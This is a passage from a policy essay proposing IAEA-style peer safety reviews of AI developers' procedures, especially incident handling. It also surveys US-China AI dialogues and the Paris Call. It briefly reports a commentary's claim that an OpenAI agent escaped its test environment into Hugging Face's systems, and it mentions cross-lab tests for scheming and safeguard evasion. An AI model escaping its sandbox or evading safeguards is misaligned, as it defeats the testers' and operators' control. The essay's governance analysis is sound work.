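Other researchers have proposed detailed reviews by independent outsiders. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes reviews that check whether a company follows its own published safety rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to see sensitive information and publish conclusions that others can rely on. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) makes a more modest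 recommendation, that the two governments exchange technical best practices without negotiating over export controls or access to American models. A South Asian-style review would combine visits like an auditor's with a scope about as narrow as that exchange.

### Do the South Asian conditions hold?

The nuclear safety reviews in India and Pakistan depended on six conditions: a civil facility that the host could separate from its weapons work, a common safety standard, reviewers who were peers, the host's consent, confidentiality, and a shared stake in avoiding accidents. AI developers meet some of these conditions much better than they meet others.

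It is difficult to separate what reviewers can see from what must stay secret. Pakistan kept its weapons work at separate sites, while India relied partly on the narrow scope of the reviews. AI is more like the Indian case, because an army and a bank can use the same model. A company therefore can't keep reviewers away from military work by sending them to a different building, and has to limit what they ask about. This is easy for staff training, but harder for records that mix civil and military use. If an incident log showed that a defence ministry's staff had reported forty faults in a month, a rival could infer how heavily the ministry relied on the model, so the log would be as sensitive as the refuelling records of a heavy-water reactor.

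AI also lacks a common standard like the IAEA's. Developers mostly write their own rules, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve developers that had published theirs. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and don't make clear who decides. Several leading Chinese developers have signed a separate set of voluntary commitments. Reviewers could judge each company against its own framework, but a company with weak rules would then pass easily.

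The lack of a common standard is also a diplomatic problem. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster set a condition for substantive AI talks. The United States first had to prove that its companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. This may have been a bargaining position, but a reviewer from either country would also have to decide whose rules to apply.

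Independent peer reviewers are hard to find in AI because developers compete directly. A Slovenian engineer could review the Rajasthan plant without a conflict of interest because Slovenian and Indian plants do not compete for customers. Most of the people who know how to run the most advanced AI models work for a handful of companies that do, so the best-qualified reviewers would also gain the most from what they saw. Independent reviewers are easier to find when the review covers a narrow subject. For example, aviation investigators or cyberattack response teams could judge much of a developer's incident handling without being its competitors.

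Host consent is the easiest condition to meet, but it gives the host a lot of control over what reviewers see. India chose to show the IAEA two fairly new reactors instead of its oldest ones, and a developer could likewise offer its best-run department. If the reviewers came from a rival state, the developer's government would probably want to approve the visit too. Bucknall and colleagues note that academics already have to check partners in rival countries against sanctions lists and consult export-control rules.

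Confidentiality offers less protection in AI than in the nuclear industry because some AI secrets are easy to remember and use. Bucknall and colleagues cite the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved models' performance on many tasks. A reviewer who overheard an equally useful phrase could try it the next day, whereas someone who memorised the layout of a centrifuge hall would still have to build the centrifuges. Shoker and colleagues list precautions used in other industries, including anonymised data, trusted third parties and non-disclosure agreements. These can protect documents, but the only good way to prevent a reviewer from remembering a secret is not to reveal it to them.

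Rivals share an interest in preventing some accidents. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) describes the think tank's unofficial dialogue with Chinese experts as sustained by "mutual interest, not mutual trust". The US and Chinese governments also share a worry that non-state actors could get hold of powerful models. According to logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would discuss a protocol to prevent this.

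There is also a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides benefited and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. Commercial rivals have a weaker common interest, because a small accident at one company may send its customers to another. They have more reason to cooperate to prevent accidents that would bring new restrictions on the whole industry.

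### What would a reviewer learn?

Whether a developer can safely open a practice to review depends on what the reviewer would learn from it. The table sorts some common practices from least to most revealing. Bucknall and colleagues considered joint research rather than visits, but much of their reasoning also applies to visits.

| Practice | What a reviewer would examine | What it would reveal |
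|---|---|---|
| Staff training | Courses, drills and attendance | Almost nothing about the model |
| Incident reporting | How staff report a problem and what managers do about it | Little, unless the incident involved a new ability |
| Emergency plans | Who can shut a model down, and how quickly | Little about the model, though a saboteur would want to know the weak points |
| Release decisions | Who must approve a release, and who can stop it | Little, if the test results stay closed |
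| Tests for false or biased answers | Questions and scores | Some information about performance, mostly harmless |
| Protection of weights | Access lists, monitoring and physical barriers | How someone might steal the model |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Whether a model can help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon | The capability itself, and ways to bring it out |
| Training methods | Data, techniques and use of computing power | How to build a similar model |

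Dangerous-capability tests are a core part of AI safety work, but they reveal far more than most safety tests at a power station. When engineers start an emergency diesel generator, they find out whether it works, and an observer learns nothing about making bombs. But if a developer tests whether its model can break into the computers that control an electricity grid, the testers have to get the best performance they can out of the model, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own. The rival could also use the test to measure its progress towards the same capability. A realistic test might even describe weaknesses in a real grid.

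Release decisions are safer to open to review, but only because reviewers would see so little of the evidence. They could check that the right committee met, that it waited for the test results and that the head of safety had the power to refuse. They could not tell whether the committee was right to release the model, which might be dangerous even if the company followed its procedure perfectly.

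Incident records vary in sensitivity. Shoker and colleagues suggest distinguishing incidents that reveal a dangerous new ability, such as designing a biochemical agent, from large-scale misuse, such as a spam campaign. A developer could share most records of spam campaigns with a rival, but would have to withhold or heavily edit records of new abilities.

AI developers should be as cautious about revealing how they protect model weights as India and Pakistan seem to have been about IPPAS security missions. Bucknall and colleagues think that rivals could develop common standards for protecting weights but that each company must keep its actual measures confidential.

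### Three weeks on incident handling

Incident handling is a good subject for a first review. The following example is hypothetical and borrows its method from the OSART missions.

A developer invites eight reviewers. Two work for the body organising the review, three handle incidents at other AI companies, one comes from a cyber-emergency team, and two investigate accidents in aviation and nuclear power. Three months' notice makes more sense than the lead time of an OSART mission, because an AI company may replace its main model several times in that longer period.

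The developer and the reviewers first have to agree on what counts as an incident, which the 2023 workshop did not settle. They might choose "any event in which a model did something its developer had forbidden, or a safeguard failed, whether or not anybody was harmed". Including harmless events matters because near misses are much more common than disasters and can have the same causes.

They also agree on what the team may examine:

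- **In scope:** how employees and customers report incidents, who ranks them, how long it takes for news to reach someone who can stop the model, how investigators look for causes, and whether anyone checks that a fix worked.
- **Out of scope:** weights, training methods, results of dangerous-capability tests, the exact wording that got round a safeguard, customers' names, military uses and security measures.

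In the first week, the reviewers read procedures and interview staff, each working with a counterpart from the company. In the second, they study closed cases and watch the team on duty. In the third, they run a surprise drill, perhaps by reporting at two in the morning that a model is sending customers' files to the wrong people. They then write up their findings and discuss them with managers.

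Suppose the company recorded 400 incidents in the past year and withholds 60 as too sensitive. The reviewers choose 30 of the other 340 at random. If the company mishandled 34 of those 340, the chance that the sample includes none of them is about 4%. If it mishandled 7, the chance is about 52%. A sample of this size would therefore probably reveal a widespread problem but could easily miss a rare one.

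The 60 withheld cases are a bigger weakness, because the company might be hiding its worst failures among them. Someone with clearance, such as an official from the host country's AI testing institute, could check that each case meets the agreed reasons for exclusion. The report should also state how many cases the reviewers could not see, but only as a total, because a separate figure for military incidents might itself be sensitive.

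A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese security institute, mentions a recent incident in which an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) reportedly escaped during testing into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reviewers could ask who noticed the escape, how long it took to stop the agent, when OpenAI told Hugging Face, and whether staff had checked other tests with a similar set-up.

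A team reviewing a developer's incidents might not be able to ask how the agent got out, because the answer would explain part of the cause but might also reveal how good the model is at breaking into computers. The team might be able to confirm only that investigators had looked for the cause and tested their remedy. That is still useful, since poor investigation of causes was a recurring criticism at the Indian and Pakistani plants, but it is a shallower review than the IAEA's study of the stuck fuel channel at Karachi.

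The report could use the IAEA's categories of findings, such as recommendations and suggestions. A recommendation might be for the developer to set a time limit for telling the head of safety about a failed safeguard. A suggestion might be to consider letting night staff stop a model without waiting for a manager. The company could check the draft for secrets and factual mistakes, but not remove criticism. A public summary would follow within 90 days, with the exclusions listed on its first page. Three of the reviewers would return after six months, because at Chashma the return visit seems to have achieved more than the original advice.

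### What developers and governments do now

Current AI reviews mostly examine models, not the organisations that run them. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tested each other's systems. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, OpenAI examined how Claude models ranked conflicting instructions, how easily users could get round their safeguards, how often the models made things up, and whether they schemed. The models ranked instructions well and often declined to answer when they might have been wrong.

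This shows that direct competitors can review each other even during a quarrel. Earlier that month, Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools over an alleged breach of its terms of service. But it is limited evidence for the South Asian approach. The Claude models were already public, so a determined customer could have found most of what the tests exposed. The tests also didn't show how well either company trained its staff or handled incidents.

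Government institutes go further and test sensitive capabilities directly. The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024, and an international network of institutes has run a pilot testing exercise. These arrangements are almost the reverse of those in India and Pakistan, because governments examine what a model can do but share the work mainly with allies, and a rival's experts could not expect the same access.

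Companies also hire outside assessors. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, describes using them to check claims about dangerous capabilities and safeguards "where appropriate". The company largely decides when to invite them and what to show them, as the host does with an OSART mission.

The United States and China came closer to the proposal in September 2026, when they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using President Trump's preferred term for AI, and China calling it an AI dialogue. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House promised the next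 exchange by November. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). General advice on how to organise a test would fit this proposal, but detailed methods for bringing out a model's most dangerous abilities would not. The two governments have not yet shown which methods they would share and which they would keep secret.

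The incident channel is more like India and Pakistan's agreement to notify each other of nuclear weapon accidents than like a safety review. A government can use the channel to report an accident, but nobody visits to see how it happened. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that officials had not explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The channel also works only if the other side answers. Shoker and colleagues recall that China's military refused a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States.

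In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren would add consultation and review after an incident, involving technical officials and industry representatives. They model this on an existing agreement under which the U.S. and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. This is the closest to a safety review of the current ideas for the two governments, although it would start only after something had gone wrong.

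France's president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Paris Call on 9 November 2026, and it involves companies as well as governments. In the host's version of the text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to improve the sharing of information about serious incidents. They also promise to work on a common framework for evaluating models, which could eventually supply the missing standard. Developers agree to support evaluation by qualified independent experts, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

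Published lists of the declaration's signatories differ. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, while Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) counts six countries and ten companies. Both include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the declaration doesn't connect the main geopolitical rivals. Stanciuc also reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought it lacked enforcement power.

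### One model, two uses

The most serious objection to sharing safety practice is that it could also strengthen a rival's armed forces. Critics raised a similar objection to Canada's nuclear help for India, but in AI an improvement could spread much faster. If reviewers help a company find and fix a fault in a model that an army also uses, the army may receive the fix in the next update.

Rivals might accept this for some improvements. The United States wanted Soviet warheads to be harder to set off without permission, and it presumably also wants Chinese military AI not to misfire. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But making a military system more reliable also makes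 it more useful. A government that worried about this might tell its reviewers to hold back their best advice, much as Canada did over Karachi's fuelling machines.

Reviewing only procedures reduces the risk of helping a rival's army but doesn't remove it. Advice on why a model ignores instructions might help that army a lot, even though advice to telephone the head of safety sooner would not. Reviewers would therefore have to withhold some of the most valuable safety advice.

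### Unearned credit

A favourable review could also make a company look safer than it is. Indian television overstated the IAEA's findings at Rajasthan, and a developer could similarly exaggerate praise for its incident handling. Its advertisements might truthfully say that international experts had found its practices excellent, and many customers would conclude that its models were safe.

The misunderstanding would be worse in AI because the review leaves out more of the danger. National regulators assess the reactor designs that OSARTs don't cover, using standards that engineers have developed over decades. No equally settled method exists for deciding whether an advanced AI model is safe. A company with excellent incident reports could still be training a model too dangerous to release.

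The organisers could require the company to publish what the review excluded along with any praise. This would help careful readers, but probably not people who see only an advertisement. The auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose could justify stronger claims, because they would see the closed material. But a company will show that material only to people it trusts, and it is unlikely to trust a rival's experts.

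Companies may also decide that a review isn't worth the trouble. The compliance-review study lists drawbacks including extra costs, damage to reputation and risks to information security. After 1990, Pakistan's nuclear engineers could hope for Canadian help in return for accepting reviews. Participants in the 2023 workshop suggested rewarding cooperative states with access to data and testing facilities, but doubted that data would be enough to attract the United States or China, which already have plenty. Without a better reward, the developers most likely to invite reviewers are probably those that already handle incidents well.
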